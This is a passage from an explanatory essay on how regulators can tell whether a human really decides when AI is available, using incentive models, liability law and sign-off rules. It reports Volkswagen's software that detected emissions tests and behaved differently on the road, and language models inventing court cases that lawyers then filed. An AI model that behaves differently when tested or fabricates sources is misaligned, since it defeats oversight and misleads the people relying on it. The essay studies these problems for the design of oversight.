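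If the test is perfectly accurate, the formula's denominator is 1. When B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and each unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on higher-order thinking, the best bonus rate is 10 − 4 = 6. If higher-order thinking were worth 24 instead of 8, the formula would give −2. A principal could hardly pay teachers for low scores, because a teacher can lower scores without effort. The best bonus would then be zero, even though the test measures something valuable without error.

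Holmström and Milgrom prove a similar result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential and takes time the builder could spend finishing sooner, the best contract of this kind is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

This is compatible with the informativeness principle, under which any informative signal is worth using, because the agent in the 1979 model chooses only how hard to work. A stronger incentive can't divert her from anything else. A claims reviewer also chooses how to divide her time. If the programme penalises short reviews, she might spend five minutes on every claim, including trivial ones, and take the time from the hard cases that need forty.

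A principal can encourage work that is hard to measure by rewarding a poor measure of it or by weakening the incentive for whatever competes with it. If the insurance programme pays its contractor per claim, it strongly rewards speed. Paying for reviewers' time instead would make careful review less costly to the contractor, but would also give it a reason to pad its hours.

Some evidence suggests that firms take these problems into account. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of car dealership managers and found that firms seemed to choose the best available measure in terms of risk, distortion and potential for manipulation, and to use secondary measures to balance the incentives that the main one created. But an employer can adjust a bonus plan every year and see at least some of the damage from a bad measure in its own profits, while a regulator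 usually can do neither.

### Measures that diverge from the goal

Sometimes a measure also rewards acts that have no value at all. George Baker analysed such distorted measures in papers published in 1992 and 2002, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a simple version. An agent can do two things. They add f₁ and f₂ per unit to what the principal really wants, and g₁ and g₂ per unit to the performance measure. The best bonus rate on the measure is

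b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) · cos θ.

The ratio |f|/|g| corrects for scale, since the payment per point should be small when a measure rises a lot for little real value. If each pair of numbers is drawn as an arrow, the angle θ between the arrows shows how well the measure and the goal are aligned. When the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1. When they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and no bonus on that measure does any good.

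In the claims example, careful study adds 1 to the goal and 1 to recorded review time, while leaving an unread file open adds 1 to recorded time and nothing to the goal. The formula gives a bonus rate of 0.5. Under the model's assumptions about costs, the rule then achieves half the net benefit that a regulator could get by observing careful study directly. If software lets idling produce three times as much recorded time for the same effort, the best rate falls to 0.1 and the rule achieves only a tenth of that benefit. The right response to easier gaming is therefore a weaker incentive, though a regulator who discovers gaming may be tempted to raise the fines.

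Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying that a measure can be highly correlated with the goal and still be a bad target. A company's accounting earnings and its share price may both rise and fall with the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings encourages them to neglect the long term. A measure should therefore be judged by the actions that rewarding it causes. A study showing that long review times go with careful decisions would not justify a minimum review time, because the people studied would have had no reason to fake their review times.

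New bank accounts and school test scores were presumably reasonable signs of good work before so much depended on them. Holmström's Nobel lecture discusses Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales daily. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, investigators concluded that 44 of 56 public schools had cheated on a 2009 test, with teachers and principals correcting students' answers.

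Choosing people who care about the unmeasured part of the job may help. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) models managers who put too many resources into whatever is well measured and finds that stronger incentives on the poorly measured part only make gaming worse. Selecting the right managers can offset the distortion. Professional training and licensing may partly serve this purpose for claims reviewers, to the extent that they attract people who would be uncomfortable signing something they hadn't read.

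### Three questions to ask of any proxy

These models suggest three questions about any proxy for human decision-making.

1. Does it separate deciding from approving? The signal should appear much more often, or much less often, when a human really decided, and this should remain true after everyone knows the rule.
2. What does faking it cost? The relevant comparison is with the money that delegation saves. The cost should also fall on the faker and not on people who do the work.
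3. What else does it distort? People may neglect useful work that the proxy doesn't capture, or replace the targeted conduct with something worse.

A proxy can do well on one question and badly on another. A signature takes honest reviewers almost no effort and barely distorts their work, but it doesn't show whether the signer made the decision or only approved it. A required 2,000-word handwritten analysis of every claim would be hard to fake, at least for now, but reviewers would spend their days writing. The same questions apply to chip-hours and harmful outcomes, though these can matter to a regulator for reasons unrelated to who made the decision. Two cases from transport show different ways proxies can fail.

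### Electronic logs for truck drivers

American truck drivers may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour window. The rule is meant to prevent accidents caused by fatigue, but it limits hours because inspectors can't easily observe fatigue. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which they could falsify. On 18 December 2017 the US Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. The department had estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

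*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether it did, using data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study compared eight of these carriers, as a control group, with smaller carriers that had mostly waited until the deadline. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, the difference between their changes is the effect of the mandate.

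The devices improved compliance with the hours rule. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, hours violations fell by 43% among carriers with a single truck. Supply Chain Dive reports that, across all carriers, the share of inspections finding an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement.

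Safety didn't improve with compliance. Unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 26% among single-truck carriers. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. Heavy Duty Trucking reported somewhat stronger results from the research team, with accidents up 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks.

The researchers think drivers tried to cover the same distance in fewer hours, since many earn more by covering more miles. A driver who could no longer hide extra hours could still drive faster during the first eleven. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a criminology term for switching to a different offence in response to enforcement. The switch may have made roads less safe overall, since earlier research had found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes and a much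 stronger one between unsafe driving and fatal crashes.

The evidence for worse safety is weaker than the evidence for better compliance. Very large carriers differ from owner-operators in many ways, and their crash rates might have diverged anyway. The data also cover less than nine months after the mandate. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* nevertheless reports that Andrew Balthrop thought the increase in unsafe driving and speeding had likely caused more accidents. Fatal crashes involving large trucks rose by 5.4% per mile travelled between 2016 and 2020, but this national figure has no control group and includes the first year of the pandemic. The results do make it unlikely that the mandate reduced crashes in its first months by anywhere near as much as predicted.

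As a proxy for hours worked, the electronic log does well on the first two questions because it distinguishes long driving days from short ones and is hard to falsify. It does badly on the third because the regulator tightened control of drivers' hours while pay by the mile continued to reward speed. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the regulator might have done better to weaken the competing incentive, for example by encouraging carriers to pay drivers by the hour, since making the device even harder to tamper with would not have helped.

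### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the official US emissions test, cars ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised this test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and scaled them back on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The accusation initially covered about 482,000 diesel cars in the US, and Volkswagen soon said that the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

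The laboratory result was good evidence of how much an honest manufacturer's cars polluted on the road, but it provided no evidence about cars with the software, which would pass whether or not they were clean on the road. A pass by one of these cars therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, like the signature in the claims example. Once Volkswagen had written the code, copying it into each additional car cost almost nothing, whereas making the cars clean on the road would have required better equipment or sacrifices in performance and convenience.

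The truck logs recorded hours accurately, and drivers changed how they drove. Volkswagen's cars passed the emissions test because their software could tell when a test was under way, so the test no longer measured ordinary driving. More accurate laboratory instruments would have made no difference, since the readings were correct.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the car and the route, while the third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. About a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers it might test any car under driving conditions it could reasonably expect in normal use. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017.

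Road tests are harder to standardise, because results vary with traffic, weather and the driver. A fixed laboratory cycle lets regulators compare cars fairly and lets manufacturers know in advance what they must achieve. But a manufacturer can't easily program a car to recognise a test that looks like an ordinary journey. Nobody can attach an instrument to a claims reviewer's decision. The closest equivalent is to give her a claim that looks like all the others but on which the AI's recommendation is clearly wrong, and see whether she approves the recommendation.

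## Liability for bad outcomes

A contractor that must pay for every wrong decision has a reason to consider the harm from wrong decisions when it chooses how to decide claims, even if nobody finds out which process it chose. To apply such a rule, a court needs to know that a claimant was wrongly refused and how much the refusal harmed her, but not whether a person or a machine refused her.

### Strict liability and negligence

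Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were, while under negligence they must pay only if they took less than reasonable care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that courts mostly apply negligence and reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

His basic model compares strict liability with negligence. Let *x* be what an injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident does. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care, *x\**, minimizes this sum. Under strict liability the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so it faces the same sum and chooses *x\**. Under negligence, if courts set the legal standard at *x\**, the injurer also chooses *x\**, because spending less would expose it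 to damages and spending more would gain it nothing.

Strict liability and negligence give the same result only if courts can observe how careful people were. Under strict liability, a court has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out the best level of care and observe the actual level. If a court can't observe a precaution, it can't include it in the legal standard, and injurers have no reason to take it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Whether a reviewer reads a file before approving it is similarly hard to observe. Strict liability encourages both precautions, because people who must pay for any harm they cause have a reason to take care whether or not anyone is watching.

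Negligence also does little to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) was the first paper to develop this point. An injurer that meets the legal standard of care pays for none of the remaining harm, so it expands its activity until the benefit of one more unit equals the cost of taking care. It should stop when the benefit equals that cost plus the expected harm. Suppose someone offers the claims contractor $5 apiece to re-examine old claims. The AI costs $0.50 per claim, and its 3% error rate causes $12 of expected harm per claim. If a court would accept use of the AI as reasonable care, the contractor earns $4.50 on each claim and takes the work. Under strict liability it would lose $7.50 on each and decline. This weakness of negligence matters more with AI, because cheaper decisions may lead organisations to make many more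 of them.

Under strict liability, a claimant who expects full compensation for any mistake has no financial reason to send in complete documents. Courts can reduce or refuse compensation to careless claimants, but Shavell shows that no rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both to take the right amount of care and do the right amount of the risky activity.

### The contractor's choice

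In the claims example, the effect of liability depends heavily on the share of wrong decisions that lead to compensation. As before, the reviewer costs $20 per claim and gets 5% of claims wrong, the AI costs $0.50 per claim and gets 3% wrong, and each error costs the claimant $400.

| Rule | Contractor's cost if the reviewer decides | Contractor's cost if the AI decides | AI error rate at which the costs are equal |
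|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every error compensated | $20 + $20 = $40 | $0.50 + $12 = $12.50 | 9.9% |
| Strict liability, one error in ten compensated | $20 + $2 = $22 | $0.50 + $1.20 = $1.70 | about 54% |
| Negligence, with a signature accepted as proof of care | $20 | $0.50 | none |

With full liability, the contractor delegates, and would do so at any AI error rate *e* below 9.9%, the point at which 0.50 + 400*e* = 40. An AI that made almost twice as many mistakes as the reviewer would still be cheaper, because the saving in wages would exceed the extra damages. This is how liability is supposed to work, since the contractor weighs the cost of care against the cost of harm and claimants receive full compensation either way.

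If only one error in ten leads to compensation, the contractor would tolerate an AI that got more than half its claims wrong. A court could correct for this by awarding $4,000, ten times the harm, for each error a claimant proves. But the court would need to know roughly how many errors go unproved, and the contractor would need to be able to pay.

Under a negligence rule, the contractor never has to pay damages if the court accepts the reviewer's signature as proof of care. Unless the contractor fears losing its contract, it then delegates no matter how inaccurate the AI is.

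Even full liability for harm does not cover the programme's promise to claimants that a licensed human would decide their claims. Suppose the public values that promise at $30 per claim, apart from any effect on accuracy. Delegation saves the contractor $27.50, so society loses a net $2.50 on each delegated claim. The contractor never pays the $30, because liability charges it for harm but not for the loss of human authority over the decision. A charge of more than $27.50 per delegated claim would change the contractor's choice, but whoever collected it would need to know which claims had been delegated.

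Wrong decisions are also a misleading sign of delegation here. Rubber-stamped claims contain fewer errors, so an error is evidence that a human made the decision, with a likelihood ratio of 1.67 (5/3), and the honest contractor would pay more in damages than the rubber-stamping one. The rule makes delegation more expensive in damages only when the AI is less accurate than the human.

### Defendants who cannot pay

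Liability deters only people who have assets to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000. Such a person may take too little care, and may take up a risky activity they would avoid if they had to cover all its costs.

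Shavell finds that this problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose a precaution costs $2,500 and reduces the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%, which makes it worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the injurer with $30,000 skips it because it saves him only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500. Under negligence, he takes it because doing so frees him from liability altogether, which saves him 10% of $30,000, or $3,000. But negligence has this effect only if the court can see whether he took the precaution. Hidden delegation is therefore hard to regulate under either rule, since strict liability works badly when the defendant is poor and negligence works badly when courts can't observe the conduct.

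The claims contractor could easily be such a defendant. Over 250 working days, the AI would make 7,500 errors costing claimants $3 million, and human reviewers would make 12,500 errors costing $5 million. If the contractor has $300,000 and all the claims for damages arrive together, its owners lose $300,000 in either case, so they would base their choice on the $19.50 saved on each claim and not on the AI's accuracy.

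Owners can limit their liability by putting a business into companies with few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (New York, 1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi alleged that its owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable. A large organisation could similarly pass its claims decisions to a small company with few assets beyond a software subscription.

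Insurance solves part of the problem. An injurer with full coverage pays for expected harm through its premium, so it is less likely to take up an activity that isn't worth the risk. But Shavell finds that insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if insurers can't observe care and base premiums on it. He expects this to be easier for safety equipment than for behaviour. An insurer can check which AI system the contractor installed, but not whether reviewers read the files.

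A legislature might therefore prefer to require contractors to hold a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this remedy with compulsory insurance. Compulsory insurance tends to improve contractors' care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they can't. Asset requirements keep the owners' money at risk, but they may exclude small firms that would have done the work well.

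### The legal risk of disagreeing with a machine

If AI systems are more accurate than people, liability may push people to stop using their own judgement. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau made this argument about medicine in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). Malpractice law, the branch of negligence that covers professionals, compares a doctor's conduct with a standard of care. They argue that once machines are demonstrably better at some kind of diagnosis, courts will treat using them as part of that standard. They expect that hospitals that rely on doctors alone will then lose lawsuits, and that a doctor who overrides the machine will take "a terrible malpractice risk".

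Suppose the decisions in the claims example are yes-or-no and errors are independent. When the reviewer and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Only the AI is right in 4.85% of all claims (0.05 × 0.97), and only the reviewer is right in 2.85% (0.95 × 0.03), so the AI is right in 63% of disagreements. A reviewer who was liable for her errors would be wise to defer to the AI unless she had a particular reason to trust her own view of the case.

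Froomkin and his co-authors worry about what happens once machines take over diagnosis from doctors. Demand for human diagnosticians would fall, and fewer people would train for the job. The records used to improve the machines would increasingly contain the machines' own diagnoses and the results of treatments based on them. If a system consistently misread some set of symptoms, there might be no independent diagnoses to reveal the mistake. They propose making meaningful participation by a doctor part of the standard of care, and accept that this would be expensive because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor. Courts would also have to determine whether a doctor had participated meaningfully, an inquiry that outcome liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

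Experiments with mock jurors support part of the argument. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. Each participant read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality, and the researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI. In a case about a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

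Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported a scan as clear. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from one half to one third. Bernstein suggests that jurors may otherwise assume an AI system rarely makes mistakes. A radiologist's lawyer therefore has good reason to present the system's error rates.

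How doctors use the system also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after. The extra reading before seeing the result also ensures that she forms her own view, but it takes time. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that radiologists who are afraid to disagree with AI will order more follow-up tests, which patients must undergo and everybody pays for.

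Another series of experiments separates whether the doctor followed the AI's advice from which treatment the doctor chose. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a case in which a patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision about a chemotherapy dose.

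| Average rating by US adults | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor went against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient received the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Patient received a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreement with the AI added 0.42 points whether the patient received a standard or a non-standard dose. Among the German doctors, it added about three-quarters of a point for a non-standard dose, and the smaller difference for a standard dose could have been due to chance. German adults gave clear credit for agreement only when the dose was standard.

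These are modest differences on a seven-point scale, and Tacconelli and colleagues tested a single cancer case that always ended in harm. A doctor who overrides a bad recommendation may prevent both the harm and the lawsuit, so the results don't measure the total legal risk of disagreeing. They do suggest that a doctor who expects a lawsuit is somewhat safer agreeing with the AI. Liability can therefore weaken her real authority by penalising disagreement, even if her employer doesn't.

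### Who takes the blame

Liability can also fall on someone who had little control over the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

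One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing through the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also left a recurring fault in the filters unrepaired. The operators did make the accident worse, but early news coverage focused on their errors and paid much less attention to the people who had designed the controls and run the plant.

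Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault because she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on one person's attention during long, uneventful drives.

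Jurors may shift blame in a similar way because the AI can't pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the system. About 36% assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Jurors who had blamed the AI moved some of that blame to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure. That range is too wide to show how common the problem is, but any fault moved to the victim can reduce her compensation.

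Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow use of joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This rule lets a victim collect everything she is owed from any one defendant who shares the fault. Suppose a court finds the claims contractor 80% responsible for a $400 loss and its AI supplier 20% responsible, and the contractor has no money. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim gets $80. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all $400 from the supplier. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions takes the other approach in discrimination cases, dividing liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

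California came close to protecting health workers from being blamed for AI failures. Its legislature passed AB 2575, which, according to National Nurses United (2026), would have let workers override AI outputs without fear of retaliation. The bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a worker's failure to override the system broke the chain of causation (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The nurses' union said this would prevent companies from scapegoating staff. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition that included hospitals and physicians objected that workers could override the software without review or supervision, which might harm patients.

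Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He did sign AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers keep their independent professional judgement when they use AI advice, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. It does not include the vetoed bill's specific protection for nurses who use their own judgement and disagree with that advice.

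### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers who delegate work to them sometimes cite these cases in their filings. Courts already punish this without needing proof that anyone used AI, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists and lawyers are responsible for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over cases that ChatGPT had invented.

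A June 2025 High Court judgment in London shows why proof of AI use is unnecessary. A barrister had cited nonexistent cases and denied using AI to find them. The judges reasoned that she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either could justify contempt proceedings. They referred her to her professional regulator instead.

The penalties have not visibly stopped the practice. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about invented material in court filings. It contained about 120 cases in May 2025, had more than 500 that November, and passed 1,000 in early 2026. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and public embarrassment had evidently failed to deter others.

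The rising total is weak evidence against deterrence, because it counts the filings that courts caught, not the share of all filings that cite invented cases. If the use of AI for legal research grew tenfold while the number of caught filings grew eightfold, the rate relative to use would have fallen by a fifth. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for invented citations. Many of the people in the database represented themselves, so they had no licence to lose and may never have heard of earlier penalties.

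Liability could also deter invented citations completely without reducing delegation. A lawyer can let an AI choose her arguments and write her brief, then spend twenty minutes confirming that every case exists, or have software do it. The brief would contain no invented citations, but the client would still be relying on the AI's judgement of which arguments to make.

### Product liability, insurance and settlements

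The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

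The directive will rarely help with delegated decisions. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as a wrongly refused insurance claim. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers. A contractor's over-reliance on an AI system does not make the system defective if it works as well as its maker promised.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have applied to fault-based claims. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and in February 2025 announced plans to withdraw it. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive did not need to cover harm from a human's assessment when the AI had only supplied advice. Defendants would therefore have had a reason to insist that a human had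 made the decision, and claimants would have had to prove otherwise.

American law differs from state to state. According to LegiScan, California bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company sued by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the product was defective.

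Settlements can deter defendants because they cost money, but they often reveal little about how anyone made the decision. Penn State notes that most malpractice cases end in settlements outside the public record. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers and deployers can also negotiate who bears the risk of an AI failure, either in their contract or when they settle. An AI supplier with enough bargaining power could make the claims contractor responsible for all errors, even though the supplier is better able to prevent them. If the contractor goes bankrupt, claimants may have no one to collect from.

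Insurers are trying to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. A company with plenty of assets may become more careful if it has to bear its own losses, but a company with few assets has little reason to. These exclusions also give companies a reason to hide their use of AI, since a company whose policy excludes AI can keep its coverage by maintaining that a human made the decision. A claimant who wants the insurer to pay may have reason to accept that claim.

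### Harms without a claimant

Many losses never lead to a legal claim. A wrongly refused claimant may not realise the decision was wrong, and a lawyer would cost her more than the $400 at stake. A group lawsuit could make small claims worth pursuing, but someone would first have to notice the pattern and gather the files.

Other losses have no identifiable victim. If Froomkin and his co-authors are right that a profession could lose the ability to check its machines, no single patient could show that this caused her injury. On an ordinary day at the claims contractor, the AI decides about 970 of 1,000 claims correctly. The programme promised those claimants that a licensed human would decide, but they have no financial loss for a court to compensate.

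## Required sign-off by a licensed human

A sign-off rule covers every claim, including the 970 a day that the AI would decide correctly. Nobody has to show that a claimant lost money, and an inspector can check compliance by looking for a signature. But signing takes a second and deciding takes 15 minutes, so claimants get a human decision only if something makes the signer decide the claim before signing.

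### What a licence adds to a signature

A licensed signer has proved some competence to the state, owes a duty to the public as well as to her employer, and can lose her livelihood if she breaks her profession's rules. An American engineer, for example, usually needs a degree, about four years of experience and two exams before a state will license her and let her use a professional seal. Many building and infrastructure plans must carry such a seal before authorities will accept them.

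An engineer who seals a plan also vouches for how she worked on it. She may seal only work in her "responsible charge", which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines as active engagement from conception to completion. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if she took no part in the design.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from its ethics board, concerns an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor had recently retired. The engineer used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to design groundwater infrastructure, then checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the designs only a cursory look. The client later found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required.

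The board did not object to AI drafting as such. It held that the engineer had kept direction and control of the report, much as if an intern had written the first draft, though it criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private data and leaving out citations. But it found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the designs. The board expects an engineer to set the constraints, challenge the AI's recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. It found no general duty to tell the client about the use of AI.

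The client discovered the poor review only because the designs contained errors. If the AI had got the dimensions and safety features right, the cursory review would still have broken the rule, but the client would have had no reason to complain. As design software improves, engineers who seal work they have barely read will be caught less often because their designs will contain fewer mistakes.

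### Laws that require a human reviewer

Several states now require a clinician's judgement before a health insurer refuses to pay for care. They are responding to what KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes as growing use of AI in reviewing claims. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's history and circumstances, as well as the treating provider's recommendation. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

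Washington's SB 5395, passed in 2026, will require a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, according to *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026). Reviewing a decision is in principle a smaller task than making one, but in practice an insurer can document either with a doctor's name and a date.

Khan sorts American bills and laws on human review into four categories. The table gives an example of each and adds a way an organisation might game it.

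| Khan's category | What the human must be able to do | Example | Possible gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Be involved in some way | Virginia's HB 1642 (2025), on criminal justice decisions | Add an approval step that takes a second |
| Worker in command | Reject, modify or override the output | The proposed federal Right to Override Act, for healthcare workers | Provide an override button and discourage its use |
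| More weight for the worker's evaluation | Gather independent evidence | California's SB 947, a 2026 bill on hiring, firing and promotion | Have an AI assemble the "independent" evidence |
| Protected tasks | Perform the task without a machine substitute | Illinois's SB 3702, a 2026 bill on nursing | Describe the AI's assessment as a summary |

Gathering independent evidence is harder to fake than a review, because it should leave notes, call records or documents that a rubber-stamping reviewer would not produce. It also takes much more work. Washington's SB 5956, another 2026 bill, would bar the schools it covers from disciplining a student on the basis of an algorithmic prediction without a separate human investigation.

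Khan also identifies laws under which human review removes a duty to disclose AI use, and warns that even a cursory review can become an "escape clause". For example, California's AB 3030, in force since 2025, requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A provider who only skims the message can remove the notice, which leaves the patient worse off than if no one had signed off, because she has less reason to question what she reads.

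In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of European rules that exempt decisions involving a human. They compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

### Why signers stop studying cases

Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate who makes proposals explains how a licensed signer can keep formal authority over every case while losing real authority over most of them. The signer is the boss, and the AI is the subordinate.

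The signer chooses how hard to study a case. With probability *E* she learns enough to pick the best outcome herself, which is worth *B* to her. If she doesn't, the AI has an answer with probability *e*, and she approves it. That answer is worth α*B* to her on average, where α measures how well it fits her aims. If neither of them has an answer, she approves nothing and gains nothing. Studying costs her g(*E*), so her expected payoff is

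E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

She should study until a little more study would cost as much as it gains her:

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E).

The left side shrinks as *e* rises, because approving the AI's answer already gives the signer a share αe of the value. In the original model, the subordinate also chooses how hard to work, but here the AI's developers fix *e*. Setting *B* to 1 and the cost of study to E²/2 then gives E = 1 − αe. The AI's answer decides a case when the AI has one and the signer hasn't learned enough to choose for herself, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, or αe².

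Suppose α is 0.9 and an upgrade lets the AI answer 95% of cases instead of half.

| | AI answers 50% of cases | AI answers 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Signer studies the case and decides | 55% | 14.5% |
| AI's answer stands | 22.5% | 81% |
| Neither has an answer | 22.5% | 4% |
| Signer's expected payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The signer's name appears on every approved decision before and after the upgrade. She is better off after it, so the model does not depend on her being lazy or confused. A law requiring her signature would not change these numbers, because she already has the right to decide.

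She would study more cases if she had a larger stake in the outcome. If the risk to her licence doubled *B*, she would study 29% of cases after the upgrade, and the AI would settle 67%. A heavier caseload would have the opposite effect. If other work made each unit of study four times as burdensome, she would study fewer than 4% of cases, and the AI would settle 92%.

The result also depends on when the signer starts studying. In the version above, she starts before she knows whether the AI has an answer. Aghion and Tirole also describe a version in which the boss waits for the proposal. A signer who waits gains only 1 − α from studying, so she studies 10% of the AI's recommendations, regardless of how often it makes them. The AI would then settle 45% of cases before the upgrade, instead of 22.5%, and 85.5% after it. A law that requires a doctor to review an algorithm's denial uses this less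 favourable order.

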